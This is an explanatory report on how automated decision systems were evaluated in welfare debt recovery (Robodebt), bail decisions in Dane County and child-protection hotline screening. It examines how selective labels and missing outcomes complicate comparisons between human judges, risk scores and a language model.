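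Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring no income. For simplicity, assume the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
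| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he received | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $50 |

He owes nothing, but his employer reported $26,000 for the year. The system averages this to $1,000 a fortnight and calculates that he should have received only $50 each time. The supposed overpayment is $450 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $5,850. A 10 per cent penalty could bring the bill to $6,435.

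Averaging can also hide real overpayments. If someone on benefits all year earned $2,000 in a single fortnight and didn't declare it, the average would be only $77 a fortnight, below the $100 threshold, so no debt would appear. Many different fortnightly patterns can add up to the same annual total, but the system assumed equal earnings in every fortnight.

That pattern was rare. Peter Whiteford, who analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission, reported on Austaxpolicy that the share of recipients with earnings whose income was stable over the year ranged from under 3 per cent for youth payments to between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. He also described Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit for the next six, much like the man in the example. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404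 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

As in Michigan, having staff handle the cases would not have fixed this by itself. The department ran a manual version in 2015, but it still used the tax office figures to raise a debt when people didn't respond.

### Refunds, courts and the Royal Commission

Amato took the government to the Federal Court, which declared in November 2019 that averaged income could not establish that a debt existed. Shortly before the ruling, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the unpaid debts.

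*Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) gives the full count as 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The Federal Court's earlier figure, which appears in the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, was 433,000 people and $1.73 billion in debts. A "false" debt is one that had no legal basis. As in Michigan, some of these people had probably been overpaid, and the Royal Commission acknowledged that some did owe money.

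People received about $112 million in 2022 from a first class action settlement. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. Some will wait until at least mid-2028, when the first individually assessed payments are due.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues in 2015 and the other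 by misleading the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared four others.

Robodebt is hard to explain as a purely statistical failure, because better evidence about accuracy might not have stopped people who were willing to hide legal advice. But such evidence would have made the scheme harder to defend. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers relied on his report for years. At most, this finding meant that the software calculated correctly from the information it had, not that people owed the money.

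### Who had to find the payslips

In Australia, the department could have required employers to produce many of the missing pay records, as its officers had done for years. This took staff time, and the projected savings depended on avoiding it. The system instead filled in the missing figures with an average and left the accused person to prove the average wrong.

That was often impossible. The department asked about periods up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department also deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so people would have to respond online. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department demanded documents it had the power to obtain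 itself.

Many people never saw the demand because it went to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The system treated no reply the same as a failed explanation, so it could give someone a debt just because they had moved house.

In Michigan, too, a claimant who couldn't get the agency to look at the weekly figures had to present them on appeal. The agency acknowledged that hearings often revealed facts it had never had. Since August 2015, its staff have made every fraud finding themselves, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information, so the agency again does at least part of the work of finding evidence.

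### Why so few people appealed

Michigan's review, a rare check on unappealed decisions, showed that an agency can have a low appeal rate even when most of its decisions are wrong. People had taken 4,955 of the 67,739 cases through appeals, or about 7 per cent. When the agency reviewed the unappealed findings, it reversed 70 per cent of them. If it had instead assumed that people who are falsely accused will complain, and so counted every unappealed finding as correct, it would have reported that at least 93 per cent of its findings were right.

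The gap was even wider in Australia, where Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebts reached the tribunal that hears such appeals. People first had to go through an internal review, and they had to understand how the department had calculated the debt, which its notices didn't explain. Appeals therefore produce selective labels, in this case only for people who had the documents and the confidence to appeal.

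The department didn't use the few labels it got. Tribunal members repeatedly set debts aside because averaging alone couldn't prove them. The department followed their directions in each case, didn't appeal and kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't learn from them.

Checking 200 randomly chosen flagged files against employers' pay records before the launch would have been far more informative. The department would then have known the share of false debts to within about seven percentage points. Instead, it launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual version.

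### Reform by late 2026

Australia has mostly fixed its process for individual complaints. Carney describes changes that make it harder for a department to bury adverse tribunal rulings, and public servants now have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. But he argues that systemic errors will still come to light only if enough people appeal, which didn't happen with Robodebt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. The framework still doesn't exist. In July 2026, the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own version in September, described in her *Automated Decision-Making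 (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), but the government is unlikely to support it.

Automation has meanwhile continued to spread. iTnews reported that human assessors collected the data for a tool that set aged-care funding levels but couldn't override its result, so their only role in the loop was to supply inputs. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that Parliament passed a disability-insurance bill in August. iTnews described the bill as letting computers make decisions that call for discretion or judgment. According to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), the government was due to resume some of its harshest automated welfare penalties in late October, more than two years after it began suspending them over IT errors and failures to implement the law.

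## Bail decisions in Dane County: three modes compared with outcomes missing

A bail court can't look up what an arrestee would have done under a different decision, whereas the Michigan and Australian agencies could have looked up most of the earnings they guessed at. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, still used a randomised trial to compare a judge deciding alone, a judge advised by a risk score and the score deciding alone, even though the score never decided a case in the trial.

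### The bail decision

A person arrested in Dane County soon appears before a court commissioner, whom the research articles call a judge. The judge chooses between a signature bond, which costs nothing, and cash bail, a set sum the person must deposit before leaving jail. The law presumes the person innocent, so the judge has to weigh the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble against the risk of a missed court date or a new crime.

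A signature bond is a false negative, or missed risk, if the person is then arrested again. Cash bail is a false positive, or needless, if the person would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Court records show the missed risks but not the needless cash bail. When people pay cash bail and go free, the records show only how they behaved with their own money at stake. The court has only selective labels because it can't observe the counterfactual outcome, which is how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

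The problem affects many courts. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 60 per cent of Americans live in places where judges use risk assessment tools.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Before the Dane County trial, the best-known approach relied on differences between judges. In many courts, judges get cases roughly in turn, so each sees a similar mix of defendants, yet some detain far more of them than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used these differences to test an algorithm without guessing any missing outcomes.

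Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each handle 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail, for example by missing court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 104 fail. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 releases, whose outcomes are all on record, and has the algorithm detain the 100 it rates as riskiest. If 50 of those 100 failed, 85 failures remain among the other 800. The algorithm then matches the strict judge's detention rate with 19 fewer failures.

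This tests a human-then-AI mode, because the algorithm only adds detentions to those the lenient judge ordered. The method therefore can't evaluate full delegation without a further assumption about the people that judge detained, and it can't evaluate any policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to New York City. In one simulation, an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failure to appear in court. The simulation re-ranked all defendants, including those whom judges had detained, so it had to assume that the detained defendants' outcomes were missing at random. The paper used the comparison of lenient and strict judges to check that assumption.

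All of this depends on cases reaching judges almost at random. If the lenient judge gets more shoplifters, the comparison fails. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe related studies that use judges' detention rates as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in detention unrelated to the defendant. These studies also assume monotonicity, which holds when a stricter judge detains everyone a more lenient judge would detain. One judge who is tough on drug charges and another who is tough on domestic violence would violate this assumption. The method needs many judges with quite different detention rates, which a small county may not have.

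### Randomising the advice

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) randomised whether the judge saw the algorithm's advice, so they didn't need to rely on differences between judges. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, a simple formula that uses age and nine facts about a person's criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and it flags people with a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policies and resources to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. Below, "the score" means this recommendation.

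From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received the score in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The article analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. A longer version, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), gives the number of cases in which the judge and the score agreed. A computer can calculate the score for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

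| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Judge not shown the score (943 cases) | Judge shown the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Seeing the score raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), from about 70 to 75 per cent. The judge granted 705 signature bonds with the score and 705 without it, so the number of people given cash bail barely changed. The score recommends cash bail for about 36 per cent of people, while the judge imposed it on about 25 per cent.

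### Why the unknown base rate cancels

Nobody knows how much of the cash bail was needless, so the judge's error rate can't be calculated in either group. The difference between the two rates can still be estimated with only the usual sampling error.

Call people safe if they would have no new arrest on a signature bond. Every safe person gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is needless. In each group, then:

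share of safe people = correct signature bonds + needless cash bail

Nobody knows the share of safe people, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, on average. Setting the two sums equal and rearranging gives:

needless (with score) − needless (alone) = correct (alone) − correct (with score)

Court records contain everything on the right-hand side, since a correct signature bond is simply one with no new arrest. They also contain the missed risks. If a needless cash bail is c times as costly as a missed risk, the effect of the score on the total cost of errors is:

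[missed (with score) − missed (alone)] + c × [correct (alone) − correct (with score)]

When c is 1, this is the difference in error rates.

For example, if each group has 1,000 people and 750 of them get signature bonds, the judge alone might have 150 missed risks and 600 correct releases, and the judge with the score might have 140 and 610. At least 610 people in each group must then be safe, since 610 had no new arrest after release by the judge with the score. At most 850 can be safe, since 150 had a new arrest after release by the judge alone.

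| Safe people per 1,000 | Errors, judge alone | Errors, judge with score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | 150 + 10 = 160 | 140 + 0 = 140 | −20 |
| 730 | 150 + 130 = 280 | 140 + 120 = 260 | −20 |
| 850 | 150 + 250 = 400 | 140 + 240 = 380 | −20 |

The judge's error rate could be from 16 to 40 per cent, but the score prevents 20 errors per 1,000 people in every row.

The derivation allows judges to use information that isn't in the recorded features, such as an arrestee's demeanour. But it assumes that the score affects arrestees' behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that this assumption would fail if a judge told an arrestee about the score and the arrestee behaved differently as a result.

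It could fail in two other ways. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score, so an arrestee could have heard about it from a lawyer. The full recommendation also covered supervision, and Ben-Michael and colleagues leave conditions such as monitoring and drug testing out of their analysis. If the judge put more high scorers under supervision, and supervision prevents crime, a signature bond isn't the same treatment in the two groups, and the share of safe people no longer cancels.

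A judge who sees scores in half of all hearings may learn from them and decide the other half differently. The researchers used only first arrests to make this less likely. An earlier check on the same trial found no sign that one case's score affected the next decision.

### Why the score alone gets only bounds

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision. The score's recommendations are available for every case, though, so the researchers could compare them with the judge's decisions using the same four types of case. One such comparison uses the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the score.

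The judge and the score agreed on a signature bond in 510 cases and on cash bail in 149, so in each of these cases they are either both right or both wrong. Nobody knows how many of the 149 people were safe to release, but this doesn't affect the comparison. In 195 cases, the judge granted a signature bond and the score called for cash bail. The records show which was right in each of these, because the person was released and either had a new arrest or didn't.

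That leaves the 89 people, or 9.4 per cent of cases, whom the score would have released but the judge didn't. If all 89 would have had a new arrest, the score makes 89 more errors than the judge on these cases. If none would have, it makes 89 fewer. That range of 178 errors alone adds about 19 percentage points to the width of the bounds on the difference in error rates.

To see what we can still conclude from the bounds, suppose that 60 of the 195 people who would have been held only under the score were arrested again and 135 were not.

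| Score's errors minus judge's errors | If none of the 89 would have had a new arrest | If all 89 would have |
|---|---|---|
| Missed risks | −60 | +29 |
| Needless cash bail | +46 | +135 |
| All errors | −14 | +164 |

With these numbers, the score definitely imposes more needless cash bail than the judge, but the records can't show which of them misses more risks. The score probably makes more errors in total, though it could make slightly fewer. The finding about needless cash bail would hold if fewer than 106 of the 195 had a new arrest.

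The other half of the trial narrows the bounds. Because cases were randomly assigned, the people whom the score would release are similar in both groups, so an outcome from either group is informative about both. When the judge saw the score, more of these people got signature bonds, and the outcome remained unknown in only 7.4 per cent of cases. The bounds on the difference in error rates are therefore at most about 15 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculate the bounds separately for people with different recorded features, which can narrow them further.

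Researchers can test any other algorithm on the same cases without running a new trial, as long as they can work out what it would recommend. The bounds are tightest for algorithms whose recommendations are close to past decisions. An algorithm that released everyone would leave the outcome unknown in about a quarter of cases.

### Results for the judge and the score

Showing the judge the score had no statistically significant effect on the overall error rate, missed risks or needless cash bail. This was also true for men, women, white people and non-white people separately. The published article reports these results for new crimes, and the longer version reaches the same conclusion for missed court dates and new violent crimes.

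Ben-Michael and colleagues call the estimates relatively precise, but the trial can rule out only a large improvement, not one of a few percentage points, which could still be worth having. If about a quarter of the people with signature bonds were arrested again, groups of this size give a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points either way on the difference in error rates. The margin is this large partly because the judge released the same number of people in both groups. Any drop in missed risks would then come with a nearly equal drop in needless cash bail, and the two changes would add up in the error rate.

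Relying on the score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. This holds for the whole sample, for men and for non-white people, but the results for women and white people are inconclusive when the outcome is a new crime or a missed court date. The score and the judge generally didn't differ significantly on missed risks.

Whether this makes the score worse overall depends on c, the weight given to a needless cash bail relative to a missed risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested c from 0.01 to 100 to see at which values the data favour one side.

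| Outcome the court wants to avoid | How common it was | Data favour the judge over the score if c is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Any new crime | 25% | 1.78 |
| Missed court date | 18% | 1.63 |
| New violent crime | 5% | 0.35 |

Below these values, the data favour neither the judge nor the score, and no value of c in the tested range favours the score. According to the article's summary, the judge is preferable when the two errors are about equally bad or needless cash bail is worse. That slightly overstates the case for the judge, since 1.78 isn't very close to 1. For new crimes, the score's overall error rate was significantly higher only among non-white people.

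The threshold for violent crime is low because so few people commit one that nearly all cash bail is needless by that standard. At a threshold of 0.35, the data favour the judge only if a missed violent crime is less than about three times as bad as a needless cash bail. Many people would consider it far worse than that, and for them the trial is inconclusive.

These results seem to conflict with those from New York, where an algorithm easily beat the judges, but the two algorithms were very different. The New York algorithm learned from a huge number of local cases, while Dane County's Public Safety Assessment is a short formula. The New York simulation also held the jailing rate fixed, while the Assessment recommends cash bail far more often than the judge imposes it. Some of the needless cash bail may therefore come from too strict a cut-off, which a county could change, rather than from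 poor ranking.

The researchers also looked for the best way to combine the judge and the score. The best rule they found for showing the judge the score limited it to people with fairly high risk ratings and a violence flag. This lowered the estimated error rate by just 1 percentage point compared with never showing it. A similar rule for when the judge should follow the score gained 0.4 points in the worst case.

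### A language model as the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues then tested whether a different algorithm, the open large language model Llama 3, would do better. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a judge in Dane County and should release the person if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, or assign cash bail if the risk of a missed court date or new crime was too high. They listed the same characteristics of the person that go into the Public Safety Assessment and asked for a decision and an explanation. They set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt.

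Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, overall and in every subgroup, for all three outcomes. As with the score, its missed risks generally didn't differ significantly from the judge's. The longer version of the article describes Llama 3's overall error rate as higher than the judge's.

This is decent evidence against replacing the judge with Llama 3 and that prompt, but weak evidence about language models in general. The model got no examples of past cases, no rearrest rates for Dane County and no guidance on how to weigh the two kinds of error. Much stronger models have also come out since. The researchers have published the data, so anyone can test a newer model on the same cases.

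### What the full trial added

The comparison of the three modes uses only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. According to the documentation for *aihuman*, the team's software package, the interim data are included "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions".

Danser and colleagues summarise the final results after a two-year follow-up, which agree with the interim finding that the score didn't help. New crimes occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the score and 27 per cent without it, which isn't a significant difference. Violent crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. The summary doesn't repeat the comparison between the judge and the score alone, so the evidence for that result is still the interim data.

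The score influenced judges' decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when the judge didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

Danser and colleagues offer two guesses about why outcomes stayed the same. The first is that the score doesn't predict risk well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those rated at high risk of missing court weren't much more likely to miss it than those rated at low risk. Selective labels could account for some of this, because if judges kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the ones who got out would look safer than high scorers in general.

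The second explanation is that bail hardly affects behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not another.

If that's right, it undermines the error measure used to compare the three modes. The measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have had a new arrest on a signature bond, even if cash bail wouldn't have prevented it. If a quarter of people would have a new arrest on a signature bond but cash bail could deter only 5 per cent of all people, about four in five of these "correct" decisions wouldn't prevent an arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what a person would do under both options. An earlier analysis of the trial divided people into preventable, risky and safe cases on that basis, but this requires stronger assumptions because researchers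 can observe each person under only one decision.

The results also come from a single county. The article treats the decision-maker as one judge, so it does not show how much the effect of the score varies from judge to judge. A less careful judge might gain more from the score, or be easier to outperform with the score alone.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues list four unpublished before-and-after studies of reforms that included this score or a similar one:

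- Two found that releases without bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no change in missed court dates or new crimes.
- One found that missed court dates fell from 30 to 24 per cent and new crimes from 20 to 15 per cent.
- One found a temporary rise in releases and a longer-term rise in missed court dates.

Studies like these can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The only other randomised trial of a bail risk tool that the researchers know of has a similar problem, because it combined a simple risk tool with reminder phone calls. The combination raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14 to 60 per cent, with no significant change in missed court dates.

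### Accuracy and fairness when outcomes are missing

The Dane County score did worst for non-white people, so a court might want to know whether another algorithm could be more accurate without being less fair. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) address this question with a "fairness-accuracy frontier". An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm with the same inputs can improve on its accuracy for either of two groups, or its fairness between them, without doing worse on another of these three measures. This question matters legally in the United States, where an employer's selection procedure can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

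Missing outcomes make the frontier hard to find because they affect the accuracy of both the current algorithm and every possible replacement. An analyst has to consider each possible pattern of missing outcomes and apply the same pattern to all the algorithms. Liu and colleagues make this calculation manageable when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means statistical parity, under which both groups get the harsher decision equally often. Parity simplifies the calculation because it depends only on decisions, not on the missing outcomes.

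In some cases, a single alternative to the current algorithm can be constructed that is more accurate for both racial groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. For example, suppose the two groups are equally large, and take 100 people from each who all have the same recorded features. Judges released 80 people from each 100, and 10 of those 80 had a new arrest. The current algorithm gives all 200 people cash bail.

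| Errors per 100 people in each group | If none of the 20 held would have had a new arrest | If all 20 would have |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail for everyone | 90 | 70 |
| Release for everyone | 10 | 30 |

Releasing everyone with these features reduces errors by at least 40 in each group and lowers both groups' cash bail rates by the same amount, so the gap between those rates doesn't change.

The October 2026 draft contains no results from real bail records, and Liu and colleagues are still developing the software and applications. Their method also doesn't extend to every definition of fairness. A court might prefer to equalise needless cash bail between groups, but that quantity depends on the missing outcomes. For such measures, Liu and colleagues can estimate the frontier if outcomes are missing at random and the overlap condition holds, but bail judges can easily violate both conditions.

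## Child-protection hotlines: an algorithm advises and workers decide

In Dane County, researchers could see whether someone on a signature bond was arrested again, but a child-protection agency often can't find out whether a child it decided not to visit came to harm. Several American counties still give their hotline workers an algorithm's risk score, and researchers have tested one of these tools against hospital records, which the agency did not produce.

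*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports that American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children. Many callers are teachers, doctors or police officers, who are legally required to report any suspicion of maltreatment. Workers then have a few minutes to decide whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the home, or screen it out, in which case many families never learn that anyone called. A needless investigation frightens and stigmatises a family, and a missed case can end in a child's death. In California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

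### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Developers would ideally train a screening tool on whether the child was later abused or neglected, but nobody has that record. Many incidents are never reported, children often recall them poorly, and doctors' diagnosis codes for maltreatment greatly understate how common it is.

The usual label is therefore removal, the agency's placement of the child in foster care within two years of the call. Removal is one of the stronger signs of serious concern in an agency's files, but it is a proxy label and can be wrong in both directions. Some children stay at home in danger because nobody visits, and they are recorded as "not removed", just like children who were never at risk. Agencies also remove some children from homes that support could have made safe.

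Other proxies, such as re-referral (another call about the same child), can be worse, because a neighbour with a grudge can call repeatedly. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, first used a tool that predicted both removal and re-referral. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that the county dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

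### When the screen displayed the wrong score

Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016. State law required an investigation of every report that alleged legally defined abuse, so the score mattered only for other reports, which mostly alleged neglect. Those other reports made up 79 per cent of referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

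Workers saw a score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gave to any child in the report. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but workers could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

The county then discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros for parts of a family's history, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. Most were close to the correct value, but some put a family on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold. No ethics board would approve an experiment that showed workers false risk scores for real children, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how workers responded to such scores.

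De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores. They analyzed 11,802 referrals, after excluding those without a score, those the county was legally required to investigate, and those that belonged to an open investigation.

| Referrals | Share that workers screened in |
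|---|---|
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, corrected score higher | almost 60% |
| Other referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | around 30% |

Workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones. For cases that should have been mandatory screen-ins, their screen-in rate was about the same whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They still paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 per cent, but the rate for cases with a corrected removal score of 18 or more rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

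The workers could do this without noticing the fault, because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's real records in the county's data system. If those records listed two earlier removals, a worker would probably want an investigation whatever the score was. The study is good evidence that workers drew on other information, but it doesn't show that they could catch an error in a number they couldn't check. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors ask whether people hired later would do as well.

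"Wrong" here means different from the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction of removal or another call. Investigators' later decisions offer a partial check. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they opened a case for services in more than half of the investigations where the corrected score was higher, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so it can't have influenced them directly, but they work for the same agency and probably share many of its assumptions.

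Under full delegation, the county would have investigated every family that the tool flagged by mistake. With workers deciding, it investigated 57 per cent of them. Human review was an incomplete safeguard, although some of the families investigated may have needed a visit for other reasons.

### A randomised trial checked against hospital records

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, read out each new report, discussed it and reached a unanimous decision. For a randomly chosen half of households, the team could also look up a risk score.

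The tool, a form of logistic regression, predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It used several hundred facts about the family's past, mostly its earlier contact with child protection. Its AUROC was 0.76. The chance of removal was below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at a score of 15, and 48 per cent at a score of 20. Workers knew that the tool had no access to the new allegation, and their training included examples in which a high score should not lead to an investigation. They recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

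Grimon and Mills evaluated the tool by linking the children to statewide hospital records. Using later removals would have meant evaluating the agency's decisions against its own later ones. Hospital staff had no part in the screening decisions, and the developers hadn't trained the tool on hospital data.

| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
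|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 543 | −69 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −16 (12%) | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −34 (44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 (34%) | 0.142 |
| Diagnosis code for maltreatment | 12 | −2 (16%) | 0.585 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. None of the six results has a p-value below 0.05, the conventional threshold. For injuries, the headline result, the data are compatible with anything from a 43 per cent drop to a 2 per cent rise. All six changes are in the same direction, but the categories overlap, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

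Grimon and Mills also averaged the six measures into a harm index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not this way of combining them. The result holds under most of the other combinations they tried and is weakest for a simple count of visits (p = 0.100). The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5 to about 0.6 per cent, or roughly 20 fewer children, but Grimon and Mills hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

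Some of Grimon and Mills's checks make the finding more believable. For 11 per cent of the children in the score group, the tool was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to use it, and those children did no better than the group without scores. Families don't seem to have started avoiding hospitals, since the total number of visits didn't change significantly. Grimon and Mills also excluded the first 30 days after the referral, because an investigator might send a child to a doctor. The score probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

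Hospital records are also an imperfect proxy, because most children's injuries are presumably accidents and much neglect never leads to a hospital visit. Their advantage is that their errors have different causes from those in agency files.

The two kinds of record led to different conclusions, and an agency that counted only later calls would have had little reason to think the tool worked. With the score, re-referrals fell by 5 per cent. Calls from the police, whose reports investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5 per cent, while calls from school staff and other educators rose by 7.6 per cent. None of these changes was significant.

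### Better choices without following the score

Workers screened in about 30 per cent of families for investigation whether or not they had the score, and in both cases the rate was nearly the same for high and low scores. Workers with the score evidently chose different families at each level of risk than workers without it.

The best evidence for this comes from the children whom workers screened out. As in the bail trial, random assignment makes the two groups equally at risk on average. Nobody investigated these children, so if fewer of them end up in hospital in one group, the workers in that group must have been better at recognising which children were safe. The screened-out children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when workers had the score, though this result is also borderline. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when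 workers had the score, compared with 6 per cent when they did not.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped workers even though they didn't follow it, because it saved them the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to think about what had changed. The teams' notes mentioned siblings and custody, and used words such as "new" and "prior", somewhat more often when the score was available. Almost all of the benefit was in the harder cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

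The risk of removal, which the tool predicted, also differs from the benefit of another visit, which workers may have been estimating. The county had investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so one more visit might add little. A family with a low score and a frightening new allegation may gain much more.

### How the algorithm might have done alone

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined whether the county investigated, because Colorado law rules this out. Some allegations require an investigation whatever the family's history, and others don't justify one even for a family with a score of 20. Grimon and Mills estimated the result of full delegation by ranking the children in the group without scores by risk and assuming that the county investigated the top 30 per cent.

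Because workers investigated about 30 per cent of children at every score, their choices would overlap with the algorithm's only about as often as chance would predict. In round numbers, that gives four groups:

| Who would investigate | Children per 1,000 | Outcome if the algorithm decided |
|---|---|---|
| Both | about 90 | on record |
| Neither | about 490 | on record |
| Workers only | about 210 | assumed to be no worse without the visit |
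| Algorithm only | about 210 | recorded harm minus an assumed benefit of the visit |

About 420 of every 1,000 outcomes therefore depend on an assumption. The assumption about the third group favours the algorithm because it means cancelling the workers' 210 visits does no harm. For the fourth group, Grimon and Mills tried a wide range of possible benefits.

The estimated improvement is much smaller than a benefit of 0.5 standard deviations for 210 children would suggest, because more than half of the children in the trial had no hospital visits after the referral and couldn't have had fewer. If all 210 could improve that much, average harm would fall by about 0.1, twice the measured effect of giving workers the score.

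Workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone for any benefit below 1 standard deviation, which is about twice the gap in harm between children who entered foster care and those who didn't. But Grimon and Mills call the two results "statistically indistinguishable", so the claim in their summary that humans and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation is too strong. The true advantage of workers with the score may well be larger than estimated, because the assumptions favour the algorithm, but the data don't establish that. They also can't show whether the algorithm alone would beat workers alone. The trial gives fair evidence for half of complementarity, that workers do better with the score than without it.

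A second test considered a milder change, requiring the county to investigate the children with the highest scores. When workers did not have the tool, the children with a score of 20 whom they screened out later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, so the rule might have helped them. With the tool, the figure was 0.1. Workers with the tool had apparently already found most of the children whom the rule would have caught, although this comparison involves few children.

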